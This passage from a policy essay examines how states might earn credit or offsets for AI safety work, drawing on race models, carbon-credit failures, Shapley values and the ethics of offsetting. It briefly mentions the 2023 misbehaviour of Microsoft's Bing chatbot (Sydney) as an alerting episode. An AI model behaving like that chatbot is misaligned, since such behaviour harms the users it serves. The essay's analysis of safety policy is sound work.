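The risk also depends on how far apart the competitors are. If enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance of winning with its current capability, it may gamble on an unsafe version of the technology, so helping it catch up can make the race safer. A laggard with little chance of winning is less dangerous because it will probably wait. Safety assistance that also passes on some capability could make the first kind of laggard less likely to gamble, but it could make the second a serious competitor.

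### Telling rivals where they stand

Evaluations can alter behaviour in another way, by showing competitors how far ahead or behind they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that each start with a research capability and decide how much of it to give up for safety. What remains is the state's performance, *k*. The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

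*e*^(*m* × *k*ᵢ) ÷ (*e*^(*m* × *k*ᵢ) + *e*^(*m* × *k*ⱼ))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead is worth. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 62 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 5 and an 88 per cent chance if *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state can greatly improve its chance of winning by cutting safety a little.

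Publishing both states' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart compete less and can take more precautions, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In the main case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where enmity is high, publication makes the race safer on average when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. They associate low decisiveness with early research, when nobody is sure what will work, and high decisiveness with the final stages of a race.

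They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. They illustrate the danger of openness with Sputnik. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite in full view of the world in 1957, the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own programme and put a satellite into orbit four months later.

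An evaluation like the British and American test of Kimi K3, which showed a Chinese model well behind the leading American models, might therefore calm a race. If that test had found the models equally capable, publishing the scores could have made both sides less careful. A government that promises credit for publishing capability scores must commit before it knows the results.

The effects are worse if the loser of the race can also cause a disaster. In that version of the model, each state spends less on safety because it gets less benefit from the spending, part of which protects a rival that may win. The loser can also cause a disaster if each country's risk is independent, which is the best starting assumption for loss of control.

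### Postponing a failure

Safety work can also hide a danger until it has grown. Guest and colleagues worry that methods which work on today's AI systems but not on more capable ones will persuade people that the problem is under control. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, whose misbehaviour attracted wide attention in 2023. Microsoft could apparently have used human feedback to make the chatbot behave better. They think it may have been good for the world that it did not, because the episode alerted many people to alignment problems without doing much harm.

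Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, turn a similar thought into a general argument against safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would improve her grip and let her climb higher, so anybody who gives it to her exchanges a few broken bones for a deadly fall. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
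2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that nobody should provide safety measures. They offer it as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but its conclusion is highly implausible. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't make the instruments more dangerous later.

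Safety measures can increase the expected damage from AI by delaying the first failure until the technology can do more harm. Suppose AI has a 50 per cent chance of failing each year without safety measures and a 10 per cent chance with them. A failure in the first year does one unit of damage, and the damage doubles with each further year of progress. If only the first failure counts, the expected damage over ten years of development is 5 units without safety measures and 44.5 with them.

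But the result depends on how long development continues. Over five years, the expected damage is 2.5 units without safety measures and 2.2 with them, so the measures are worth having if governments stop development after the fifth year. *AI safety a climb to Armageddon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the argument overlooks the main measure safety advocates want, a pause or halt in development. This is a good objection because a halt keeps AI from becoming more powerful before it fails, so the third premise doesn't apply.

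Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. In the example, if the yearly chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the chance that AI ever fails is less than one in five, and the expected damage over ten years is under one unit. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures always depend on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety requires great precision that destruction doesn't, and that even a brief period in which danger outpaces safety could be disastrous. These are reasons to doubt that safety will keep up, but they are far from showing that failure is certain.

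Other critics propose limiting the damage when AI fails, as a net protects a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that mitigation can keep pace with very powerful systems, though they concede that a measure that both prevents failures and limits their damage could be a great idea. One could also reject the focus on the first failure. If a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town and then a city, stopping the first attack makes the first successful one larger, but it still saves the village. Cappelen and colleagues accept that cases like this need a more careful accounting of everything that follows.

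The argument is strongest against crediting tools whose main effect is to let developers keep scaling up. It hardly applies to respirators, repaired software or a working shutdown mechanism, so it doesn't justify refusing credit for all safety work.

### Evidence outside the models

Nobody appears to have measured risk compensation among AI developers. The case for it rests on theory and on other technologies, where the compensation is often only partial. Modeling Cooperation notes that seat belts and bicycle helmets still protect people even if users take somewhat more risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile and satellite races as examples of how governments react to news about a rival, to illustrate their model rather than test it.

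Training with human feedback is the most plausible case in AI of safer technology encouraging developers to take more risks. By making language models more reliable, it may have given some companies the confidence to release more capable ones than they otherwise would have. But those companies were also competing for customers, and their computing power was growing rapidly. A company that adopts a new safeguard and then releases a larger model may have planned the release all along.

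Governments negotiating a credit therefore have no measured estimate of how much developers will compensate for safer technology by taking more risks. They will probably give some contributions too much credit if they ignore this compensation. But assuming that it always cancels the whole benefit would deny credit to useful work, based on models whose results vary with the enmity between competitors, the information they have and the size of the safety improvement. It is more reasonable to expect some compensation where developers have been holding back because of the danger, and less where cost or regulation limits them.

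### When rivals accept safety technology

Risk compensation can occur only if a rival adopts the safer technology. Nuclear weapons are the best precedent, because an accidental or unauthorised explosion could endanger a state's enemies as well as the state itself. Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from launching or detonating a weapon without a secret code. A military has some reason to refuse them, because they may make a weapon harder to use quickly in a war.

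*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding 2024) compares cases where the United States shared nuclear safety technology with cases where it did not. In the early 1960s, the United States told the Soviet Union about the basic idea of permissive action links. After the Cold War it shared more complex safety and security technology with Russia, but withheld it from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan around 2000. Ding attributes much of the difference to how complex the technology was. A government can explain a simple idea in a conversation. To share complex technology, scientists must pass on practical know-how without giving away secrets, and they need to have built up trust to do that.

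The Soviet Union learned about the locks while it was the main enemy of the United States, so hostility alone evidently doesn't prevent sharing. A common interest in safety doesn't guarantee it either. China and the United States began to cooperate on civil nuclear safety and security after their political opening in the early 1970s. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China was a latecomer "eager to learn" and the United States was eager to resume scientific ties. Two countries racing to build the most capable AI may lack both conditions.

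RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the lesson of the nuclear locks to AI and warns that technical help with safety could also advance China's capabilities. It suggests that the United States might do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting. The state receiving help may also be wary, since a rival's software could contain a hidden weakness or reveal how the receiving state's systems work. In the example of the three states, C could overcome some of A's distrust by publishing a simple method that A's engineers can check and rebuild. A is much less likely to adopt a complex tool that works only with C's help, however good it is.

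Contacts between experts can make later cooperation possible, but governments may not use them. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago. According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue.

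## Measuring a contribution

Suppose A and B have started using C's safety tool, and C asks for an offset in return. The other parties to the agreement need to know how far the tool has lowered the risk of a catastrophe, and how much of that reduction is due to C. To find out, they have to choose a unit, estimate what would have happened anyway, check who uses the tool, subtract any capability side effects, and divide the credit between C and anyone who helped. They also have to decide how to handle their uncertainty, which will be large.

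### A unit for risk

The obvious unit for measuring a contribution is a percentage point of yearly catastrophe risk, because C's duties depend on the same quantity. Credits should expire, because safety methods can stop working when developers train a new generation of models. A state should receive only one year's credit for a tool that fails after a year.

AI risk can't be measured directly, so negotiators may prefer something they can count. Under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), one country can pay for emission cuts in another and count them towards its own target. The UNFCCC's *Guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6, paragraph 2* (2021) measures the cuts in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but also lets the countries involved agree on a different measure that fits their targets, such as the amount of renewable power they install.

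An AI agreement could similarly count the share of frontier training that runs under a particular safeguard. If the parties had promised to raise that share, C could claim credit for the part that runs under its tool in other countries, and inspectors could check the claim. But this works only for duties measured in the same unit, so the parties couldn't use it to decide how far to raise the ceiling on C's own training.

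Another option is to convert risk into money. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 per cent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified.

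Measuring contributions in dollars makes very different ones comparable, but it also turns small errors in estimated risk into large sums. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a hundredth of a percentage point of risk is worth $1,000 per American, or about $340 billion for the whole country. No method can estimate the effect of a safety tool that precisely. The economist Charles Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that "we don't quite know what the risk is". His case for spending doesn't depend on knowing, since he thinks even a 1 per cent risk would justify large sums. An offset requires a much more detailed estimate, because governments have to work out how much a single tool changed the risk.

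### What governments could count

Six kinds of evidence are available, and a state could inflate every one of them.

| Measure | What it captures | How a state could inflate it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Effort | Call capability work safety work, or overpay | Auditors with access to laboratories' accounts |
| Publications | Findings that others can read | Split one result into several papers | Databases can count papers, but only specialists can judge them |
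| Downloads | Interest in a tool | Have a program download it repeatedly | The platform that hosts it |
| Adoption by frontier developers | Use where the risk arises | Persuade friendly developers to install it without relying on it | Inspectors inside the companies |
| Benchmark gains | Changes in a model's measured behaviour | Train on the test, or choose an easy one | Independent testers with private questions |
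| Expert estimates of risk | The whole effect, including persuasion and training | Choose or lobby the experts | A panel from several countries with a record of past forecasts |

Spending is the easiest measure to obtain but the least informative about risk. A failed project counts as much as a successful one that cost the same, and a state that gets a result cheaply receives less credit than one that overpays for it. Spending is a suitable measure when a state's duty is to contribute money, because money is what it owes.

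*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on countries' control over AI, compares France, the United States and China by the number of articles they publish per million inhabitants. Adjusting for population is reasonable when comparing how research-intensive countries are, but it would be wrong when calculating a credit, because a useful finding lowers risk by the same amount whether it comes from a large country or a small one.

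Download counts can be badly misleading. A frontier developer may download a tool once and copy it to every machine it owns, while a student project may download it again each time someone edits the code. The count would make the student project look like the more important user.

Adoption by frontier developers is a better measure of a safety tool's contribution, but it is hard to verify because companies tend to treat their training methods as trade secrets. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh name two models for their proposed review of countries, the World Trade Organization's trade policy reviews and the International Atomic Energy Agency's supervision of nuclear activities. To verify adoption, governments would need something closer to the nuclear model, with inspectors who can see a tool in use.

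Many safety benchmark scores rise with a model's general capability, so gains are weak evidence that a safety tool works unless testers compare the same model with and without it. Even this comparison only measures the change in the share of bad answers, and a tool that halves that share does not necessarily halve the chance of a catastrophe.

Only expert estimates are already stated in terms of risk. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers for a 2024 paper, and the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was at least 5 per cent. A panel could ask experts how much C's tool has reduced the risk, but the experts would have little to base an answer on. Their estimates are most useful for work that produces no other evidence of its effect, such as persuading a reluctant government to accept inspections.

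Organisations already score countries on AI governance, but they don't measure reductions in risk. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses public information to assess 24 countries' preparedness on 22 indicators, and warns against treating the result as a ranking. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Without such reports, nobody running a crediting scheme can tell whether a safety tool has made incidents rarer.

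The scoring in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) works somewhat like an offset. A country earns points for its policies, its civil society's work and its wider conditions, and loses points if it has AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. Good policies can therefore make up for dangerous systems in the final score. But the index rates governance, so a point gained and a point lost need not represent equal amounts of danger.

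### What would have happened anyway

A reduction in risk is additional if it would not have happened without the contribution or without the credit, which are separate tests. If B was about to publish an equally good tool, C's tool made little difference. If C would have published its tool without a reward, the tool still reduced risk, but the credit did not cause that reduction, and raising C's training ceiling adds avoidable risk.

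Carbon markets have struggled with both tests. A project such as a wind farm or a protected forest earns a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide emissions it has supposedly prevented, and the buyer can set the credit against its own emissions. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) compared the credits with the reductions that academic researchers could find. They used screening software to rank almost 65,000 publications, then kept only randomised trials and observational studies with a credible comparison, such as similar land outside the scheme. This left 14 studies of 2,346 projects, and 51 studies of similar activities that had sold no credits, which they used only to interpret the results.

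For each project, they calculated

share of credits that were real = additionality × reduction achieved ÷ credits issued

Additionality runs from 0, for a project that would have gone ahead anyway, to 1. The reduction achieved is

baseline emissions − (project emissions + leakage)

Leakage means emissions that the project pushes elsewhere, for example when loggers move to the next forest.

The projects had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits ever issued. About 812 million of the projects' credits probably represented no real reduction, leaving only about 16 per cent that did.

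| Type of project | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% | Some plants produced more of the gas while they could earn credits for it |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% | Developers exaggerated how much forest would otherwise disappear |
| Destroying SF₆, another waste gas | 16% | Plants greatly increased the gas they produced |
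| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overstated how much people used the stoves |
| Wind power in China | None detected | The wind farms did not appear to need the credits |
| Forest management in the United States | None detected | Owners were already logging less than the baseline assumed |

The overall figure is approximate. Probst and colleagues entered zero where studies found no statistically significant effect, although studies can miss small effects. On the other hand, they left out double counting and the risk that a protected forest later burns down, both of which would mean the credits represent even smaller emission reductions. They also found suitable studies for only six types of project.

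An AI scheme could easily repeat these mistakes. The American forest rules often set the baseline at the regional average for a type of forest. Landowners who had logged less than average for decades joined and earned credits without changing anything. If an AI agreement credited states for publishing more safety research than the average, states that already do so would also earn credits without changing anything.

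The Chinese wind farms earned most of their money from electricity, so credits probably made little difference to whether anyone built them. The same may be true of a company that sells AI agents, which will study how to make them reliable whether or not its government can claim credit for the research.

A sound technology can fail to deliver its benefits because of how people adopt and use it. In one Indian trial, researchers gave efficient cookstoves to 96 of 187 households, chosen at random, and found no significant fall in firewood use. Two-fifths of the households that received a stove kept using the old one as well, and the researchers suspected that some families were cooking larger meals, a form of risk compensation. Counting the stoves handed out would have missed these effects, just as counting downloads of a safety tool can miss how people use it.

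The waste gases are a more worrying case because the credits led some chemical plants to produce more gas so they could earn more by destroying it. At two plants, the amount of SF₆ rose to as much as 85 times the standard estimate. An AI company could similarly leave a fault in its model so that its government could claim credit for fixing it later.

HFC-23 projects still did better than the others. Probst and colleagues point out that companies generally have no business reason to destroy waste gas unless somebody pays or forces them to. They suggest that schemes could accept only types of project that are likely to be additional. In AI, the equivalent would be safety work with little commercial value, such as running private tests on other countries' models.

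Even careful researchers can disagree about a baseline. Two teams studied the same 26 forest projects. One concluded that 10.5 per cent of the credits were real and the other 18.5 per cent, and their results for individual projects were only moderately correlated. Both teams could compare the projects with other forests. A government that wants to know when B would have built C's tool has no similar comparison, and must rely on B's word and some guesses about B's research.

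### C's ledger

We can now apply the steps to C's claim in order. If everybody adopted the tool, it would cut the risk from A and B by 1.5 percentage points. Suppose B uses it everywhere but A uses it in only 40 per cent of its frontier development, so that the tool covers 60 per cent of their combined risk. Also suppose that half the benefit would have come anyway, that the tool's side effects on capabilities add 0.2 percentage points of risk, and that a partner in another country did half the work.

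| Step | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reduction in other states | | 1.5 |
| Weight by adoption | 1.5 × 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Remove what would have come anyway | 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Deduct capability side effects | 0.45 − 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Divide with the partner | 0.25 × 0.5 | 0.125 |

C's own development still adds 0.75 points of risk. A credit of 0.125 points offsets a sixth of that, so C's duties fall by a sixth. C might have expected a much larger reduction, since the 1.5 points at the top of the ledger are twice the risk its development still adds.

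If the side effects are 0.5 points instead of 0.2, the balance before division is −0.05, and C's share is −0.025. The tool has then done slightly more harm than good outside C. A consistent scheme would count 0.775 points against C, but few governments would accept a credit that can become a penalty.

The 0.2 points of side effects must also exclude whatever would have happened anyway. C might argue that half of the capability gain would have, so it should answer for only 0.1 points. That is fair if C also excludes benefits that would have happened anyway. If it halves the side effects but claims the full 0.9 points of benefit, its share comes to 0.4 points, more than three times what it should be.

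C's tool has also lowered the risk that C itself creates from 1 point to 0.75, but this reduction shouldn't count toward C's credit because it has already reduced C's duties, which are based on 0.75 points instead of 1. Adding the 0.25 points to the credit as well would raise the credit to 0.375 points and cancel half of C's duties instead of a sixth.

If every risk in the ledger were ten times smaller, including the side effects, C would still offset a sixth. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree on C's offset, provided that they agree on the proportions. For example, they might all accept that A produces four times as much risk as C, or that the tool cuts an adopter's risk by a quarter.

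The proportions are uncertain too. Suppose the tool covers between 40 and 80 per cent of the other states' risk, between a quarter and three-quarters of the benefit would have come anyway, and the side effects are between 0.1 and 0.4 points. C's credit then ranges from 0.4 points, enough to cancel over half of its duties, to −0.125 points, in which case its duties should rise by a sixth.

Carbon schemes are supposed to handle uncertainty by estimating conservatively, so that they err towards issuing too few credits. The same rule makes sense for AI offsets, because an undeserved offset allows dangerous training. A central estimate would be enough for grants, since an undeserved grant only wastes money.

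Under a cautious rule, C would get no credit, because the low estimate is below zero. C could improve its position by providing more evidence, perhaps by letting independent testers measure the side effects or by helping A document where it uses the tool. The rule puts new kinds of safety work at a disadvantage because nobody yet knows how to measure their effects, so governments may want to support such work with grants.

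### When two contributions work only together

C and its partner divided the credit by the work they had done. Often this is impossible, because neither contribution has any effect without the other. Suppose C writes a tool that A distrusts, and B sets up a neutral laboratory that can vouch for it. The tool and the laboratory together cut global risk by 2 points, but neither would reduce it alone.

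One way to give credit is to measure how much higher the risk would be without each contribution. If either C's tool or B's laboratory were missing, the whole 2-point reduction would be lost. Each state therefore gets credit for 2 points, which makes 4 in total, twice the actual reduction.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, gives each the reduction that follows its arrival, and averages over every possible order:

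credit to *i* = average over all orders of (reduction once *i* has arrived − reduction just before)

If C comes first, the risk doesn't fall until B is added, so B gets 2 points and C gets none. If B comes first, C gets the 2 points. Averaging the two orders gives each 1 point, and the credits add up to the reduction.

The method also accounts for whether a state can be replaced. Suppose a fourth state, D, has a laboratory as good as B's, so that the tool works with either. C then gets 1⅓ points, while B and D get ⅓ of a point each. C earns more because no other state can supply the tool.

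The Shapley value can assign credit wrongly when one contribution duplicates another. If C's tool could cut risk by 2 points on its own and B then publishes a copy, each gets 1 point, although B's tool has changed nothing. Crediting each contribution only with the reduction in risk it made when it arrived would solve this problem. But in the case of the tool and the laboratory, that rule would give all the credit to whichever came second, because risk did not fall until then. Governments would have to decide whether two contributions complement or substitute for each other before they could choose a rule.

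States could also gain points by counting their agencies separately. If B's laboratory needs two agencies and each counts as a contributor, the three necessary parties get two-thirds of a point each, and B's total rises from 1 point to 1⅓. The calculation should therefore treat each state as one contributor. Even then, with ten contributors, governments would need to estimate the risk under 1,024 combinations, almost none of which has ever existed. A cruder method is already used in research statistics. *Who Can Change Course?* counts articles by fractional authorship, which divides a joint paper among its authors' countries. An equal split of this kind may not be accurate, but negotiators could carry it out.

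### Whether a company's work counts for its state

Companies do much of the work that might earn credits, and a government may have done nothing to bring it about. For example, when Anthropic released its software for automated safety research, it was far from obvious that the United States had contributed.

There are precedents for counting work by non-government bodies. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* includes five indicators of what civil society organisations do in a country, so their efforts raise the national score. The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* lets private bodies take part in its crediting mechanism if a state authorises them. Authorisation makes a government answerable for the claim, but it doesn't show that the government caused the reduction in emissions.

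The best argument for counting a company's safety work is that if its training runs add to its home state's risk contribution, it seems inconsistent to leave out the safety tools it publishes. By the same reasoning, a government that wants credit for a company's research would have to accept responsibility for the company's models.

The argument weakens if the purpose of a credit is to change what governments do. A company may publish a safety tool to attract researchers, reassure customers or head off regulation. If its government is allowed a higher training ceiling as a result, the credit rewards a decision the government did not make. Crediting only contributions that resulted from government action, such as a grant or a law requiring publication, would serve that purpose better.

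Symmetry seems right for calculating national risk, as long as the company's work passes the same additionality test as everyone else's. Commercial work will often fail that test, at least in part. But a grant meant to encourage governments should reward only what the governments themselves have done.

Large companies also work in several countries. One might have its headquarters in C, its safety team in B and its computers in A. If credit goes to the country where the headquarters is, the company can shift the credit by moving its headquarters on paper, as companies shift profits to low-tax countries. Dividing credit by where the researchers work is harder to manipulate, and the same rule could apply to public projects. If some contributors to Inspect, the British testing software, worked for other governments, part of the credit would belong to those countries.

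### One reduction, one claim

When A adopts C's tool, A's risk falls, and so do its duties if they depend on risk. If C also gets credit for that reduction, both states have counted it. Climate negotiators have tried hard to prevent this double counting. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental organisation, cites analyses showing that it could cancel the entire benefit of countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement.

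The Paris Agreement requires countries to avoid double counting when they account for their targets. Under its crediting mechanism, a country that hosts a project can't count an emission cut towards its own target if another country has used it. Under the UNFCCC guidance, when one country transfers a cut to another, the buyer subtracts it from its reported emissions and the seller adds the same amount back to its own, so the cut is counted only once.

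The figures below illustrate the adjustment in the three-state example, assuming full adoption and no other deductions. They are the percentage points of risk for which each state owes duties.

| State | Actual risk | C gets credit, no adjustment | C gets credit, A and B add it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Total | 5.25 | 3.75 | 5.25 |

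Without the adjustment, the states owe duties on only 3.75 points of risk, although the world still faces 5.25. If the agreement uses those duties to keep global risk below a limit, risk will exceed the limit even if every state complies.

With the adjustment, A and B become safer but owe as much as they did before. A seller in a carbon market receives money for giving up its claim, whereas A and B receive the tool, which they may not think is enough, especially if it slows their models down. The parties could divide the claim instead. If A and B keep half of the reduction, they owe duties on 3.5 and 1.75 points, and C's 0.75 points fall to zero. The total is still 5.25.

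Two other parts of the guidance would be useful for AI. Countries have to use a transferred cut in the same target period in which it occurred, and a similar rule would stop a state from using an old safety tool to excuse a new generation of models. The guidance also provides for expert reviewers to check that all the countries in a deal report the same thing, and for procedures to handle confidential information. An AI agreement would need confidentiality procedures even more, because its most important evidence may be inside private laboratories.

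### Why carbon is easier

A power station can calculate its carbon dioxide emissions from the weight of the coal it burns. Even with a unit that everyone accepts, carbon schemes went wrong, mostly over baselines and assumptions about behaviour. An AI scheme would face the same problems and would also have no accepted unit for measuring reductions in risk.

Experience doesn't help much, because the catastrophe has never happened. In the example, with additive risk, the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe is 93 per cent without the tool and 94.75 per cent with it. These chances are so close that a quiet year is very weak evidence that the tool works. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is about 48 per cent without the tool and 58 per cent with it, so even a quiet decade would be weak evidence. By then, the models C designed the tool for would be long out of use.

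Carbon projects are also numerous, so researchers can compare forests inside a scheme with forests outside it. They can't make a similar comparison for a global catastrophe because there is only one world to observe. A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same damage wherever it comes from, but the value of reducing one country's risk by a percentage point depends on how that risk combines with other countries' risks.

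Researchers can still measure precursors to a catastrophe. They could give C's tool to a randomly chosen half of a group of developers and count how often each half's models help with a forbidden request. This test would be as sound as the cookstove trial and would provide better evidence than most carbon credits have. But no experiment can settle whether a tool that prevents common failures also prevents the rare catastrophic one, so somebody has to judge that.

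Climate negotiators were wary of crediting countries for emissions that never happened. In the UNFCCC guidance, they left open whether countries could trade "emission avoidance" and asked a technical body to examine the question. Any credit for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe would also be credit for avoidance.

### What an AI offset would cost

A few people have tried to put a price on offsetting AI risk, though for individuals and not for states. One estimate, posted on an online forum, asks how much a person who subscribes to an AI model should give to safety charities to cancel the harm. The answer is 87 cents for every dollar of the subscription, or about $17 a month for a $20 plan. The reasoning can be written as

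donation per dollar = *v* × *s* × (*H* ÷ *T*)

Here *v* is how much an extra dollar of revenue adds to an AI company's value, and *s* is the share of that value that the company raises from investors and spends. *H* is the yearly cost of offsetting all the harm that frontier companies do, and *T* is their total yearly spending.

In the estimate, the middle value for *v* is 7, based on the typical ratio of a start-up's value to its revenue, though Anthropic had raised money at 36 times its revenue. The value of *s* is between 5 and 20 per cent, and *T* is $66 billion for 2026. *H* ranges from $0.3 billion to $10 billion, assuming that safety groups spend $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough. The results below combine these values in different ways.

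| *v* | *s* | *H* | Donation per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5% | $0.3 billion | 0.2 cents |
| 7 | 10% | $0.3 billion | 0.3 cents |
| 7 | 10% | $10 billion | 11 cents |
| 36 | 20% | $10 billion | $1.09 |

The highest result is almost 700 times the lowest, and every input comes from the estimate itself. The 87 cents is an average over many such combinations of inputs, and a small chance of very high costs pulls it well above the median of 6 cents. Somebody who wants to be fairly sure of cancelling the harm would therefore pay much more than somebody who wants a better-than-even chance.

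Even the input that looks most reliable is doubtful. The estimate takes the roughly $63 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised in 2025 and assumes that this is half of the industry's total and will last 18 months. Those figures give $84 billion a year, not $66 billion, which lowers the price by about a fifth. The weakest input is *H*, which the estimate's author admits having no clue about. The calculation also assumes that enough money would make AI safe, which the author calls clearly false.

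Another informal estimate begins with a 2017 judgement by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an extra $10 million could remove 1 per cent of the existential risk from AI. Multiplying by 100 gives $1 billion to remove all of it. Spread over 20,000 AI researchers, this comes to $50,000 each, although the estimate gives $45,000. If a safety researcher costs $100,000 a year, that is enough to fund roughly one for every two people who work on capability. But the multiplication assumes that removing the last 1 per cent costs no more than removing the first. If each $10 million removes 1 per cent of whatever risk is left, $1 billion removes only 63 per cent. The estimate also treats a single payment as a yearly one, without explanation.

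A lower price comes from the forum discussion *Jacob Watts's quick takes*. Watts wanted to buy access to a model from a safety organisation instead of an AI company. One reply suggested that donating $10 a year would more than offset a $20 monthly subscription, which is about 4 cents per dollar. Asked to justify the figure, the commenter admitted they hadn't really thought about it, but said anyone who wanted more precision could assume that a given percentage increase in safety spending cancels the same percentage increase in capability spending.

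The rule is simple enough to appeal to negotiators, but it makes an offset cheaper the less the world spends on safety. If safety spending is $100 million and frontier spending is $66 billion, a state responsible for a tenth of the frontier spending could offset its $6.6 billion with $10 million of safety work. Under the subscription estimate's range for *H*, the same state would owe between $30 million and $1 billion.

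## Whether reducing one risk can excuse imposing another

Even if the parties agree that C's tool removes at least as much risk as C's development adds, C may still have done something it had no right to do. Philosophers have debated this problem most thoroughly in the case of people who buy carbon offsets to make up for their own emissions. Their conclusions need some adjusting to apply to states.

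### The case for offsets

Broome (2013) argues in *The public and private morality of climate change* that a person's emissions harm others and are therefore unjust, but that the person can avoid the injustice by offsetting them. In a passage from *Climate Matters* (2012) that Baras (2023) quotes in *Carbon Offsetting*, Broome reasons that because warming depends on the total amount of gas in the atmosphere, someone who adds a tonne and removes a tonne has, on balance, added nothing and harmed nobody.

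Barry and Cullity (2021) restate the argument in terms of risk. They ask whether a risky act becomes permissible when paired with another act that lowers risk by the same amount, and answer that it depends on how the second act works. In a later article, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, they imagine a lottery that will harm one person in a hundred. Everyone has a numbered ball in a bag, and somebody shakes the bag before the draw. Shaking the bag very probably changes who is harmed, but it makes nobody more likely to be harmed, so the shaker has imposed no risk.

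Their more realistic example is a river with a town downstream. Meg's motor boat releases a toxin, but she also runs a machine that extracts as much toxin as she adds. Peg goes rowing and releases none. The people downstream face the same danger from either trip, so in Barry and Cullity's view Meg imposes no more risk than Peg. The relevant risk is the one judged on the evidence a person could reasonably have had, since that is how we decide whether someone was reckless.

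C can make the same argument, since additive risk is lower with its development and its tool (5.25 per cent a year) than with neither (6 per cent). Everybody is more likely to survive the year than if C had done nothing, so it is hard to see who could complain that C has endangered them. In one respect the argument is stronger for AI than for carbon. A global catastrophe would strike everyone, so the people C endangers are also the people it protects.

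Broome thinks that duties of justice, which people owe to particular individuals, matter less for governments than for individuals. A government has a duty of goodness, which requires it to make the world better for its citizens. This helps C to the extent that the total risk matters more than who causes or reduces it. But offsetting the risk it imposes would hardly fulfill a government's duty to make things better.

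### Preventing a harm or making up for it

*The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting* (John, Askell and Wilkinson, 2024) separates four things that people call offsetting. Suppose Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot.

- If he catches the brick before it lands, he prevents the harm.
- If it breaks her foot and he pays her hospital bills, he compensates her.
- If he gives money to protect bricklayers' feet instead, he prevents similar harm to other people.
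- If he gives the money to a children's charity, he does a different kind of good for other people.

He avoids harming anyone only by catching the brick. The blog post *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019) gives the example of a car with bad brakes. Driving it is wrong, but repairing the brakes first makes driving it permissible because the repair removes the danger, so there is no injury to weigh the repair against.

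Each of the four kinds of safety contribution can fall on either side of this line.

| Contribution | Prevents harm from C's own models | Reduces some other danger |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety research | C applies the findings to its own models | A and B apply them to theirs |
| Open alignment tools | C's developers use the tool | Other states' developers use it |
| Shared evaluations | C tests its own model and fixes the faults | C tests A's model and A fixes the faults |
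| Defensive technologies | They stop attacks that use C's models | They stop attacks that use other models, or protect people from natural diseases |

Most of the risk that C's tool removes is spillover, which belongs in the right-hand column, so most of C's claim rests on the kind of offset that is harder to defend. If one of C's own models causes the catastrophe, it won't comfort anyone that C's tool had made A's models safer.

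### Credit for other states' caution

Barry and Cullity would probably reject most of C's claim for another reason. They distinguish between removing existing danger, as Meg's extractor does, and stopping other people from creating more. Suppose a boater pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a trip that would have released as much toxin as the boater's own, and then takes his boat out. The river is no dirtier than if Ned had gone, but Barry and Cullity think the boater has acted wrongly because he has merely taken Ned's place.

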